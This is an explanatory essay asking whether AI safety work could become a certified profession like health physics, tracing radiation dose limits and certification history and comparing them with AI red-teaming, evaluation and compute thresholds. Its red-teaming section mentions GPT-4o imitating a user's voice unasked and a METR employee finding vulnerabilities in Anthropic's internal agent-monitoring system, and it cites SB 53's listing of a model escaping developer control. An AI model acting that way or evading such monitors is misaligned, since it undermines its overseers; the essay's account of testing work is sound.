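# Could AI safety work become a certified profession, as radiation protection did?

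## Radiation protection, AI safety work and the kinds of credential

Radiation protection, or health physics, is the work of protecting people from harmful exposure to ionising radiation. Its practitioners work in hospitals, nuclear power stations, laboratories, factories and government inspectorates. The profession is small but has a good deal of formal structure: legal limits on dose, instruments to measure it, an examining board, and an officer that many sites must appoint by law.

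AI safety operations has much less of this. Its practitioners are red-teamers, who attack AI systems to find their faults, evaluators, who measure what the systems can do, and trust-and-safety staff, who write and enforce the rules for using them. In Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), Khari Johnson describes policymakers turning to evaluators as "a new class of professionals". Whether AI safety workers could become a profession as health physicists did depends partly on how similar the two kinds of work are, and an unusual hazard shaped health physics.

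### Radiation and the harm it does

Ionising radiation is energy that atoms give off as waves (X-rays and gamma rays) or particles (alpha, beta and neutrons), strong enough to knock electrons out of other atoms. It can damage DNA in living cells. Cells repair this damage very well, according to EPA's *Radiation Health Effects*, a guide from the US environmental regulator, but a cell that repairs it wrongly may die or eventually become cancerous. Everyone is exposed to some radiation. Rock, soil, air and space supply about four-fifths of the average person's dose, according to WHO's *Ionizing radiation and health effects* (2023), and medicine supplies nearly all the rest.

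Health physicists describe dose in two units. One is the gray, which measures energy. Siemens Healthineers' *Find Out About the Basics of Radiation* defines one gray as one joule deposited in each kilogram of matter. That would warm a human body by less than a thousandth of a degree, but it is enough to make a person ill because the energy breaks up individual molecules.

The gray is therefore a poor guide to harm, and the sievert corrects it in two steps. For each organ, a health physicist multiplies the dose in grays by a weight for the type of radiation, then by a weight for how sensitive the organ is, and adds up the results for the whole body:

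effective dose (sieverts) = sum over organs of (absorbed dose in grays × radiation weight × organ weight)

The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations most countries follow, gives X-rays a weight of 1, alpha particles a weight of 20 and the lungs a weight of 0.12. One thousandth of a gray of alpha radiation to the lungs alone is therefore 1 × 20 × 0.12 = 2.4 thousandths of a sievert, or millisieverts (mSv). The organ weights add up to one, so a dose of X-rays spread evenly over the whole body has the same value in grays and sieverts.

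At high doses of radiation, nausea and vomiting start within hours, and death can follow in days or weeks. Official bodies give somewhat different threshold doses for this illness, acute radiation syndrome. WHO gives about 1,000 mSv. EPA gives 0.75 gray received within minutes or hours, which it compares to 18,000 chest X-rays. The US Military Health System's page *Health Physics* gives 500 mSv, and adds that the outcome depends on the person's earlier health and on how soon and how well doctors treat them.

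A low dose of radiation doesn't cause immediate illness, but it slightly raises the chance of cancer years or decades later. By EPA's figures, about 1 in 100 people who received 100 mSv at once would get cancer from it, while about 40 in 100 Americans will be diagnosed with cancer at some point anyway. A cancer caused by radiation looks the same as any other, as the Military Health System notes, so doctors can't tell which patient's cancer came from the dose.

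Scientists still disagree about how low a dose of radiation can cause harm. WHO reports a significant rise in cancer above 100 mSv, and some studies of childhood CT scans suggest a rise between 50 and 100 mSv. ARPANSA, Australia's radiation protection agency, reports in *Health effects of ionising radiation* that there is little or no epidemiological evidence of any effect at the doses the public and most radiation workers ordinarily receive. EPA nevertheless bases its limits for the public on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that halving the dose halves the risk, down to zero. It cites laboratory and population studies in support. Its practical reason is that an extra cancer risk of one per cent, though minor for one person, means 10,000 more cancers among a million people. Health physicists therefore spend much of their time guarding against harm that may not occur, and if it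 does, they will never identify the people affected.

### A health physicist's week

A health physicist's work depends on the employer. At a nuclear power station, a health physicist may review the radiation readings of as many as 2,000 employees and supervise 70 or 80 technicians and chemists, according to NMNWSE, a New Mexico network for women in science and engineering. Procedures, emergency plans and drills take up much of the remaining time. In a hospital, a health physicist surveys every radiation source and tracks the doses that staff, patients and visitors receive. Fresno State, a Californian university, notes that the hospital's health physicist is often also its radiation safety officer, the person who runs a licensed site's protection programme.

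Some radiation protection work is outdoors. The Health Physics Society, the profession's American membership body, describes environmental health physicists collecting stream water in the woods, sampling ventilation stacks on rooftops and checking soil for contamination, while others work at a regulator's desk, verifying reports from companies. In Iowa, state health physicists inspect facilities, take samples and write up their findings, according to the Iowa Department of Administrative Services. Prospects' *Radiation protection practitioner*, a British list of duties, adds training staff, advising on the design of plant and waste disposal, and leading investigations after accidents. It also lists tact in negotiation as a requirement, since much of the job involves telling other people how to do their work.

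These jobs require much of the same knowledge. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, expects its health physicists to know radiation physics, radiation biology, detection and measurement, and how to calculate doses from sources inside and outside the body. Hospitals need the same knowledge. Prospects mentions people who start in the nuclear industry and later move to another sector.

### What red-teamers, evaluators and trust-and-safety staff produce

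A red-teamer attacks an AI system to find ways of making it do harm. The practice began in military war-gaming, where one team played the enemy against its own side's plans, and later spread to computer security (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026, *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*). NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and together with the developer.

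*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company runs red-teaming exercises with outsiders. Staff decide which threats matter and recruit people who know about them. They also choose which version of the model to test. An early version without safeguards reveals the model's raw abilities, while the released product shows what users will encounter. The testers get instructions and an interface, and record what they find. A typical record contains the prompt, the model's response, the category of harm, a rating such as low, medium or high, and an explanation of the rating. In one exercise on GPT-4o's speech feature, testers found cases in which the model imitated the user's voice without being asked.

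Microsoft's report has a more fixed form. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) list its parts in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*: the system under test, the actor the team is imitating, the techniques, the weakness that allowed the attack, and the impact. The actor may be a scammer, or an ordinary user who finds a fault by accident. The red team's responsibility ends with the finding, and product teams build the fix. Scoring varies too. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) recommend scoring the user's request and the model's response separately, and they count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. They write for Scale AI, which sells red-teaming.

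People come to AI red-teaming from many backgrounds. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) catalogues past exercises whose participants included professional red-teamers, experts in other fields and crowdworkers. Some exercises had fewer than 100 participants, and others had over 1,000. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners, who understood the task differently depending on their training. Some treated it as open exploration, others as sorting outputs into categories. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that researchers have not agreed on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of red-teaming either.

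An evaluator measures what an AI system can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. A single striking failure is a good result for a red-teamer, but an evaluator usually needs to know how capable the model is, or how often a safeguard fails. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's account of a capability assessment, which begins with quick tests. If these cannot rule out a hazardous ability, evaluators test in depth, using better prompts, extra training and software tools to draw out the model's best performance, which they would otherwise underestimate. The result is a judgement on whether the model has reached a threshold that the developer set beforehand.

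In March 2026 one employee of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, carried out a safeguard assessment, spending three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The employee found several vulnerabilities that nobody had known about. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first assessment of its kind; most outside evaluators had tested models before release, through an external interface. The work was also red-teaming by any ordinary definition, so one person can do safeguard assessment and red-teaming in the same week.

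New laws tend to refer to auditors, and auditing an AI company involves more than measuring, say, its model's skill in biology. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation running it, and "verification" for confirming a particular claim, such as how much computing power went into training. An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation's records, technology and claims by a qualified party, to assure others that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard.

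Trust-and-safety staff deal with the people who use a service. The occupation developed at social networks and online marketplaces. At an AI company, these staff write a usage policy and enforce it. The policy must translate broad concerns into categories that a reviewer can apply. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, for example, works with the red team to define categories such as hate speech, violence and self-harm, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues. Enforcement typically starts when an automated filter or a complaint flags a conversation or an account. A reviewer checks it against the policy and decides whether to take no action, warn the user, block the content or close the account. This work continues for as long as the service runs. Ahmad and colleagues point out that models tested before release may lack this layer, so a red-teamer who works only at that stage may never encounter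 it.

### Certification, licence, registration and accreditation

All four kinds of credential turn up in an ordinary American hospital.

A licence is legal permission that a person or organisation must have to do certain work. A hospital needs one to hold radioactive materials. That licence belongs to the hospital itself, while each doctor there holds an individual medical licence.

The hospital's health physicist may have a certificate from the American Board of Health Physics, which the American Academy of Health Physics dates to 1958. Certification is a body's statement that a person has met its standard, which here consists of a course of study, professional experience and an examination. The Health Physics Society's *Certification Organizations* states that certification is not a licence and gives no legal right to practise. However, the society's page on environmental careers puts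 the gain in average salary from certification at $19,000 a year.

The hospital's X-ray machines are usually on a state register. Registration puts a person, a firm or a piece of equipment on an official list. It may bring duties of disclosure and conduct, but it need not involve a test of competence. Lobbyists register in this way. In September 2026, California created a state registry for AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported.

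The laboratory that reads the staff's radiation badges has accreditation, which is formal recognition that an organisation is competent to do a stated task. A laboratory accredited for one kind of test may not be accredited for another.

In practice, people use these terms inconsistently. In Britain nobody can work as a radiation protection adviser without a certificate of competence, which lasts five years, so the certificate is in effect a licence. British "professional registration" in the same field has three levels that depend on qualifications, skills and experience, according to Prospects, which makes it closer to certification. The AI literature also mixes the terms. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme that would award auditors "tiered certifications", but they also use "certification" for an audit result that should lapse once the AI system changes. The two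 uses are easy to confuse, but an evaluator's certificate is not evidence that the model she tested is safe.

### The parts of a mature safety profession

Credentials are only some of what holds radiation protection together. Its working parts are these:

1. A limit. The law sets a maximum dose, in numbers, that a worker or a member of the public may receive in a given period.
2. A measurement. Health physicists can tell how much a person has received, in a unit that means the same thing at every site.
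3. An examined body of knowledge. The field has enough settled material for a board to write questions that have right answers.
4. An officer with authority. A named person at the site runs the protection programme and has the power to stop unsafe work.
5. Independence. The people who check the work can report bad news without losing their access or their income.
6. Liability. When careless work hurts someone, the law has a way to decide who pays, and it judges carelessness against a standard of care, the level of care it expects of a competent practitioner.

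These parts depend on one another. An officer who stops a job can point to a reading and a limit. Without them, the officer would have only an opinion to set against the manager's. A court deciding whether a practitioner was careless will look at what the profession teaches and tests.

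## How health physics became a certified profession

### Injuries, committees and the first limits

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in late 1895, and within a year people who worked with them were reporting burns. Many operators tested their equipment on their own hands. Clarence Dally, who made X-ray tubes for Thomas Edison, lost both arms and died of cancer in 1904. The harm from radium took longer to appear. In the 1910s and 1920s, American factories employed young women to paint watch dials with luminous radium paint, many of whom shaped the brush with their lips. The radium they swallowed settled in their bones, and some died of anaemia, decay of the jaw or bone cancer.

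Doctors were slow to organise against these injuries. *The Origins of the Health Physics Society* (Kathren and Tarr, 1974) traces the first attempt to April 1899, when the British Roentgen Society formed a committee to collect evidence that X-rays were dangerous. The committee had little data, and many people persisted in believing that X-rays were harmless. In 1915 a London radiologist, Cecil Lyster, persuaded the British Radiological Society to call for strict rules to protect operators. American radiologists set up a standing committee in 1920.

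Numerical limits on exposure required a unit, and radiologists agreed on the roentgen in 1928. In 1934 American and international committees recommended the first such limits, for X-rays. In 1941 an American committee added a limit for radium inside the body, based largely on injuries to the dial painters.

Radiation protection was still not a profession. The committees belonged to medical societies, and the committee members had other jobs. According to Kathren and Tarr, few people spent even half their working time on radiation protection before the Second World War.

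The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, turned radiation protection into a full-time job. Its reactors and laboratories would expose thousands of workers to radioactive material in quantities that nobody had handled before. In 1942 the project put eight people with an interest in radiation protection into a unit at the University of Chicago under Ernest Wollan, and the name "health physics" dates from that unit. Workers wore film badges that recorded each person's exposure. In 1944 the project's laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, began to train more health physicists. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the project after the war, paid for fellowships in health physics.

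### A society of their own

The Oak Ridge graduates scattered across the country and wanted to stay in touch. Elda Anderson, who ran the training from 1949, also thought health physicists needed a profession separate from the older ones around them. She used to ask her students where they expected to be in ten years.

When her former student Saul Harris wrote in the trade journal *Nucleonics* in 1952 to propose a society, the editors added a note that they saw no need for one. The secretary of the American Industrial Hygiene Association replied that radiation protection was simply a newly prominent part of occupational health. That view was reasonable, because industrial hygienists already protected workers from other hazards and could have taken on radiation too.

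In June 1955 health physicists held their first conference, at Ohio State University. The organisers handed out a leaflet with ten options for organising themselves, including joining one of four existing bodies. One evening Lauriston Taylor, who had chaired the main American committee on radiation limits since 1929, asked the audience who counted as a "qualified expert". Later that night they voted 180 to 15 to form a society, with dues of two dollars a year. A committee then explored merging with other societies, most of which were willing, but recommended against it. In June 1956 the members, by then 628, chose the name Health Physics Society.

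Status was a major reason for these decisions. Kathren and Tarr report that other scientists had snubbed some early health physicists and regarded their field as at best "semi-professional". The federal civil service classified health physicists as specialised industrial hygienists, which made them more interested in having their own credential.

### One hundred competent people

The society took up certification almost immediately. In December 1955 the committee drafting its membership rules asked for another committee to certify people as radiation safety officers. Anderson became chair of the certification committee in 1956, and it first considered a special grade of membership, then settled on a separate board. On 8 November 1958 the society's directors approved the plan and asked the committee to serve as a temporary American Board of Health Physics.

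Some members doubted that certification could mean much in so broad a field, since a person who knew reactors might know nothing about hospital X-rays. Jack Healy, one of the doubters and later the board's chairman, recalled Anderson's answer in a letter reprinted in *From the ABHP Attic* (Bronson, 1998). Anderson said the board would test the basics that every speciality needed, not knowledge of any one speciality. Otherwise, it would try to judge how a person would behave at work: whether they would turn down a job that was beyond them, could learn new things, and had good judgement.

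To decide where to set the standard, the temporary board picked 100 people it believed were representative of competent health physicists, studied their professional backgrounds, and derived minimum requirements from them. In its first annual report, the American Board of Health Physics calls these people its "guinea pigs". The method was somewhat circular, because it assumed that people with a good reputation were good at the job. But it was quick and cheap (the directors had allotted $200 to speed up the work), and practitioners could recognise themselves in the resulting standard.

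The board sent the requirements to the society's members for comment and defended them at an open meeting in June 1959. The board reported general support, but Kathren and Tarr write that many health physicists objected to the plan, the methods or the haste, some in strongly worded letters to Anderson and the board. The directors went ahead and formally established the board in October 1959.

Most of the first certificate holders never took an examination. The board offered certificates to all 100 people in its trial group, and 80 accepted, according to Moeller's *History of the American Board of Health Physics*. It waived the examination, the fees and any inquiry for six senior figures, including Lauriston Taylor, the board's own vice-president. Others who applied before the end of 1960 could also skip the examination if the board considered them especially well qualified and voted unanimously.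 To keep these judgements consistent, the members scored education and experience on a points system, and each member appraised every file separately.

Fifteen people took the first written examination, a four-hour test held in Boston on 28 June 1960. The annual report lists 11 passes, while Kathren and Tarr write that the board certified 13 of the group. On either count, more than nine in ten of the 196 people certified that year had not taken the examination. The American Board of Health Physics had decided in June 1960 that neither its certificates nor its publicity would distinguish the two groups, so outsiders could not tell who had taken it.

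The board had practical reasons to certify established health physicists without an examination. Somebody had to write and mark it, and senior people were unlikely to sit a test set by a board with no standing. As a result, the certificate's credibility rested at first on the founders' reputations, and it took years of examinations to give it a basis that outsiders could check.

The board also wanted to be independent of the society, which Healy felt strongly about, so it had to become a legal entity before it could issue certificates. New York's Department of State refused to act until the Department of Education, which handled professional licensing, had reviewed the matter. The board heard unofficially that the education department had never before allowed a private group to license or certify professionals. Incorporation took effect on 1 December 1960. Sponsoring societies could nominate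 board members, but the sitting members elected them, and once elected they acted as individuals.

### The examination

The examination settled into two parts during the 1960s. Part I covered the fundamentals of radiation protection, and Part II tested practical competence and judgement. Candidates wrote essays for both until 1968, when Part I became multiple choice. The Bureau of Radiological Health, a federal agency, paid for the new questions. Examiners added an oral examination if a candidate's marks were borderline or their experience was unclear. About 30 per cent of candidates had to take it in 1970.

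Moeller, who chaired the board from 1967 to 1970, reports that about 60 per cent of applicants in that first decade earned the certificate. The rate rose steadily with education:

| Education | Share certified |
|---|---|
| No degree | 21% |
| Bachelor's degree | 52% |
| One year of graduate training | 62% |
| Master's degree | 76% |
| Doctorate | 80% |

Candidates without a degree needed special permission to apply. The board closed that route in 2003, and now every candidate needs a degree in physical science, engineering or a suitable biological subject.

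Under the rules published by the American Board of Health Physics (2025), a recent graduate can take Part I with little or no experience. It has 150 questions, and candidates usually need about 95 right answers to pass. Part II requires six years of professional experience, although a doctorate can replace two of those years and a master's degree can replace one. Years spent taking measurements without evaluating them or acting on them don't count, because the board considers that technician's work. Technicians have had their own registry, with a separate examination, since 1976.

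An applicant for Part II must also submit a report they wrote on a radiation protection problem, and references from a supervisor and two other people. At least one of the referees must normally hold the certificate. The examination lasts six hours. Candidates answer six short questions on core topics such as shielding and dose calculation, then choose four of eight longer problems from fields such as accelerators, medicine and reactors. This puts Anderson's compromise into practice, because the certificate stays general while candidates can show what they know best. Three graders mark each answer independently against a model solution and meet to resolve large differences. The board holds Part II only once a year because it estimates that each examination takes about 2,000 hours of work to write, run and mark.

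For its first quarter-century, the American Board of Health Physics chose its examination questions without a systematic study of the job. In the mid-1980s it spent about three years on one, which its *Examination Prep Guide* describes. About 100 certified health physicists helped to list the job's tasks, rate their importance and judge how serious ignorance of each would be. The board used the results to set each subject's share of the examination, and the largest share, 25 per cent, went to measurement and instruments. Surveys in 1993 and 1999 changed very little, which suggests that the knowledge a health physicist needs was fairly stable.

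Most candidates fail Part II, even though the board screens them first. CHP Corner's *1995 ABHP Certification Exam Results* (1996) reported that 150 of 304 candidates passed Part I in 1995, but only 37 of 194 passed Part II. According to the American Academy of Health Physics, pass rates between 2005 and 2007 ranged from 46 to 56 per cent for Part I and from 20 to 39 per cent for Part II. The board blames the failures on poor preparation. The candidates it questioned about their results had studied for an average of 300 hours.

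### Renewal, and a speciality that didn't last

At first, certified health physicists promised to keep up with the field, but nobody checked that they did. The board acknowledged the problem in 1974 and started a renewal programme in 1977. Myers (1980), in *Annual Newsletter*, explains that every four years holders had to show that they still practised and had earned 16 credits from approved courses or meetings. Teaching and research counted as practice but not as study. The rule applied to everyone, including the founders, who had been exempt from the examination. People certified before 1978 had until the start of 1982 to renew or lose their active status. The four-year cycle is still in force.

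In September 1978, after more than three years of discussion, the board departed from Anderson's principle of a single general certificate and decided to offer a speciality in power reactors. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, which kept the people most likely to take the new examination very busy. Five candidates took it that year. Three failed, and examiners asked the other two to retake Part I or come back for an oral. Two experienced health physicists obtained the speciality without taking the examination, because they already held the general certificate.

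The board discontinued the speciality in 1993. From then on, its holders renewed their certification in the same way as everyone else, and the official roster has shown no specialities since 1997.

In the 1980s certificate holders formed the American Academy of Health Physics to gain a say in who sat on the American Board of Health Physics, which sets the certification standard. The two organisations merged their corporate structures in 1994, and certificate holders now have a say in choosing the board's members. According to the board's *How to Get Certified*, an outside body, the Council of Engineering and Scientific Specialty Boards, accredits its certification process.

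### What made a voluntary certificate worth having

No American law requires a health physicist to hold the certificate. In the late 1970s Victor Anderson tried to change this by petitioning the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to certify health physics staff itself, at five levels. He argued mainly that managers pressured health physicists to accept bad practice, and that a federal credential would help staff resist. The American Board of Health Physics opposed the petition in a 1979 letter, calling the existing programmes "more than adequate" and saying that a federal version would needlessly duplicate them.

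The petition was about pressure from employers, which the board's reply didn't address. It dealt with competence, and an examination doesn't protect anyone from their employer. Karl Morgan, the society's first president and a former member of the board, thought the board had largely failed on this point. In his letter to Bronson, he said many health physicists evidently saw their main goal as protecting the employer rather than the employee, and he called for a version of the Hippocratic oath. The academy's present code forbids members to compromise public safety "in favor of a private interest", and anyone can file a written complaint. The board can revoke a certificate, which takes away the holder's title but not their right to work.

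The law did not oblige anyone to get certified, but government recognition came early and probably drew people in. Moeller wrote in 1970 that several state health departments already required the heads of their radiation programmes to hold the certificate. Many states and larger cities required it of the people they approved to do radiation surveys. Two national standards bodies gave board certification as an example of what made someone a "qualified expert", which partly answered the question Taylor had asked in 1955. Federal regulators later recognised certificates from certain boards as one route to becoming a radiation safety officer.

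Government money mattered as much. Over 60 per cent of the early candidates had at least a year of graduate school, and federal programmes had supported almost two-thirds of that group. More than a fifth of applicants worked for the federal government, and many others worked at sites that the Atomic Energy Commission owned. Although certification was voluntary for the individual, the government also helped to pay for the examination.

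Private employers now seem to do more to encourage certification. Dan Sowers, who manages radiation protection worldwide for the reactor company Westinghouse, asks experienced applicants why they haven't taken the examination yet. He says in the American Academy of Health Physics' *The Nuclear Industry Is Hiring. Here’s Why Certified Health Physicists Are Ready* (2026) that the credential is valuable because it is voluntary, so holding it shows commitment. Sowers is not neutral, since he holds the certificate and has edited the academy's newsletter, but his argument is plausible for an examination that requires hundreds of hours of study and that most candidates fail.

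Employers' support has limits, though, as job advertisements often list the certificate as "preferred" but seldom as "required". In the American Academy of Health Physics' *Expert's Take* (2025), Christopher Malcolmson, who directs health physics at McMaster University in Ontario, describes a catch-22 in which people don't pursue a certificate that jobs don't require, and employers don't require one that few people have. His solution is to hire graduates without the certificate and require them by contract to pursue it once they have enough experience.

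Certificate holders are scarce. The board had certified 542 people by the end of 1970. The academy had 1,514 certified members in 2003. By 2015, according to CHP News (2015), the number had been steady at about 1,300 for eight years, as retirements and deaths roughly cancelled out new certificates. The latest firm count, for the United States in 2020, is also about 1,300, and the academy's membership page now gives only "1,000+". Few people are joining. Canino (2022), in *The 2021 ABHP Certification Exam Results Are In!*, congratulates eight people.

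The supply of students is shrinking as well. American universities awarded 77 bachelor's degrees in health physics in 2009 and 21 in 2022, according to ORISE, a research institute that surveys these programmes. Master's degrees fell from 83 to 52.

The certificate's value depends on whether employers or permitting authorities ask for it, as well as on its scarcity. In the United States, public authorities asked for it first, and enough employers followed. Canada has only about 40 holders, but Malcolmson still has to argue for the credential there, partly because the examination tests American regulations that Canadian candidates must learn but will never apply.

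### Medical physics

Medical physicists, who calculate radiation treatments and check hospital imaging equipment, got a certificate much earlier. In 1934 the Radiological Society of North America, a society of doctors, started a certification programme for them. The American Board of Radiology took it over in 1947, after a wartime delay. *The History of Medical Physics Certification* (Frey, 2020) explains that radiologists had realised in the 1920s that accurate and safe treatment depended on well-trained physicists. Medical physicists could therefore join the board that already certified the doctors they worked with, instead of building a board and a reputation from nothing.

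Medical physicists have moved further towards compulsory training than health physicists, who can still qualify through experience on the job. Candidates in medical physics could once qualify for the later stages of the examination through 36 months of clinical experience. That route closed with the 2023 examination, and candidates now need an accredited residency, according to the American Board of Radiology's *Initial Certification for Medical Physics*.

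Only Florida, Hawaii, New York and Texas license medical physicists. Most other states register them, which Frey considers generally ineffective because states often register poorly qualified people. Frey was an officer of the certifying board when he wrote this, so he had a stake in the comparison.

### The order of events

| Year | Event | Years since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 1896 | X-ray workers report injuries | – |
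| 1928 | Radiologists agree on a unit of exposure | 32 |
| 1934 | Committees recommend the first numerical limits | 6 |
| 1942 | The Manhattan Project employs the first health physicists and monitors its workers | 8 |
| 1955 | Health physicists found a society | 13 |
| 1960 | The board holds its first examination and issues certificates | 5 |
| 1977 | The board introduces renewal | 17 |

The first certification examination was held 64 years after the first radiation injuries. Radiologists did not agree on a unit for measuring radiation until halfway through that period. Certification began only 18 years after the government started employing health physicists. By then, health physicists had radiation limits to enforce and the instruments to do it, and the board could examine candidates on both.

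## Dose limits and the search for an AI equivalent

The limits that health physicists enforce apply to effective dose. For a person exposed to several kinds of radiation, the formula has a second sum inside the first:

E = Σ_T w_T × Σ_R (w_R × D_T,R)

Here D is the absorbed dose in organ T from radiation type R, and the w's are the weights for the organ and the radiation type. Because the result is a sum, doses from different sources and different months can be added together. A hospital worker who gets 0.5 mSv from X-ray machines and 0.3 mSv from radioactive tracers has 0.8 mSv counted towards the limit.

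American workers may receive up to 5 rem (50 mSv) a year, according to the American Institute of Physics. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends a stricter limit of 20 mSv a year averaged over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any one year. Both systems set a limit of 1 mSv a year for the public. These limits exclude natural background radiation and the doses patients receive from their own treatment. Skin has a separate limit of 500 mSv a year because it has so little weight in the formula for effective dose that a worker could burn a hand without coming near 50 mSv.

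To turn a dose into a risk, health physicists use the linear no-threshold model, which makes the two proportional. EPA's figure of one extra cancer per 100 people at 100 mSv then becomes one in 10,000 for each millisievert. For a power station worker who receives 2 mSv a year for 30 years, the calculation is:

30 years × 2 mSv = 60 mSv

60 mSv × 1/10,000 per mSv = 0.006, or 6 in 1,000

This worker's lifetime risk of cancer rises from about 40 per cent, the average for Americans, to about 40.6 per cent. Someone who received the full 50 mSv every year for 30 years would have an added risk of 15 per cent. The ICRP's coefficient for adult workers, about 4 per cent per sievert, gives an added risk nearer 6 per cent, partly because the commission assumes that slow exposure does half the harm of the same dose received at once. Most people would not accept either risk from a job. The limit is only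 the maximum dose an employer may impose, and the profession has relied on a second rule to keep doses far below it.

### From the tolerance dose to ALARA

The first limits had no second rule because the people who wrote them thought they had found a harmless dose. In 1925 Arthur Mutscheller, a physicist in New York, estimated how much radiation operators received in well-run X-ray rooms. The operators seemed healthy, so he proposed a "tolerance dose" of one-hundredth of the dose that reddens skin, spread over a month. That came to about 0.2 roentgens a day, which the international committee adopted in 1934. The American committee chose 0.1 roentgens, or roughly 1 mSv, so an American X-ray operator could receive in a day what a member of the public may now receive in a year.

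Genetic experiments undermined the idea that a small enough dose of radiation was harmless. Hermann Muller reported in 1927 that X-rays caused mutations in fruit flies, and later experiments found that mutations rose in proportion to dose, with no sign of a safe level. After the war, doctors found extra cases of leukaemia among the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The American committee replaced "tolerance dose" with "maximum permissible dose", which implied that some risk remained, and by the late 1950s it had lowered the limit for workers to an average of 50 mSv a year.

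If every dose carries some risk, it makes sense to reduce even legal doses. In the 1950s the ICRP advised keeping doses "as low as practicable", and in the 1970s it settled on "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. In practice, "reasonably" involves weighing costs. In its cost-benefit analyses, the NRC has valued each rem avoided, added up over everyone affected, at about $5,200. A shield that spares ten workers 2 mSv each avoids 2 rem in total, so at that rate it is worth up to about $10,000. This calculation depends on the assumption that small doses carry proportionately small risks.

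### The American plan to drop ALARA

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider ALARA and the linear no-threshold model. On 1 July 2026 the agency proposed to abandon ALARA but keep the dose limits, which still rest on the linear no-threshold model, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026).

A "graded approach" would replace ALARA, with precautions becoming stricter as the expected dose rises. Employers would still have to train workers who might receive more than 1 mSv a year, for example. But AIP reports that they would no longer have to keep reducing doses that are already below the 50 mSv limit.

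The NRC argues that ALARA adds cost and complexity without a measurable safety benefit, and that the limits are already well below the doses known to affect health. "We're just removing the ambiguity," its chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters (McDermott 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). The claim about the limits is weak, because a worker at the American limit would accumulate 100 mSv in two years, and WHO reports a significant rise in cancer above that level. The claim also fits poorly with the linear no-threshold model, under which any avoidable dose is an avoidable risk. The argument about cost is better, since ALARA prevents too few cancers at low doses for any study to detect, though this also means that no study could detect the harm from dropping it.

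The new rule may have little practical effect at first. *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (Nuclear News, 2026) explains that existing licensees would already comply and could keep their programmes unchanged. However, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists higher thresholds for public dose and effluent among the changes, and Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, warns that people living near nuclear facilities could receive more radiation than they do now.

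The comment period on the NRC's proposal ended on 31 August 2026. A few days earlier, Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, still described the change as a proposal. ASNT, a society for people who inspect materials with X-rays and similar methods, says the new rule could take effect in early 2027 if the NRC finalises it. McDermott reports that the Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA.

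### What an AI limit would have to measure

Even without ALARA, radiation protection would have a number that works as a legal limit. Doses add up, and they have a known connection to harm, though scientists dispute the exact relationship at low doses. An outsider with an instrument can check them. They are also fairly hard to manipulate, though people have tried. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, an executive at one subcontractor told workers to cover their dosimeters with lead plates.

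An AI limit would need a quantity equivalent to dose. Lawmakers and AI companies have proposed four candidates: training compute, casualties and damage, capabilities, and perplexity.

### Training compute

Lawmakers have mostly used the amount of computation that goes into training a model. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is a single piece of arithmetic. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens of text would therefore need:

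6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁶ FLOPs

This is the threshold in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10²⁵.

Compute is the candidate that adds up most like dose. Under SB 53, a developer must add the compute used in any later fine-tuning to that of the original training run, much as a worker adds this month's dose to last month's. A developer that crosses the threshold can continue but takes on extra duties, such as publishing safety information. The threshold is therefore closer to the 1 mSv at which American employers must train their workers than to the 50 mSv that no worker may exceed.

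The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold is loosely connected to harm. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He also said that relying on this threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having exceeded 10²⁶.

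Outsiders have trouble checking compute because companies usually keep it secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish said that people outside Anthropic had generally overestimated its compute figures. An inspector with access to a data centre's records would get more accurate figures. But a company can legitimately stay under the threshold by training more efficiently, which it has strong commercial reasons to do.

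### Casualties and damage

SB 53 also sets numerical thresholds for harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be one of the kinds the law lists, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set the casualty threshold at 100 people.

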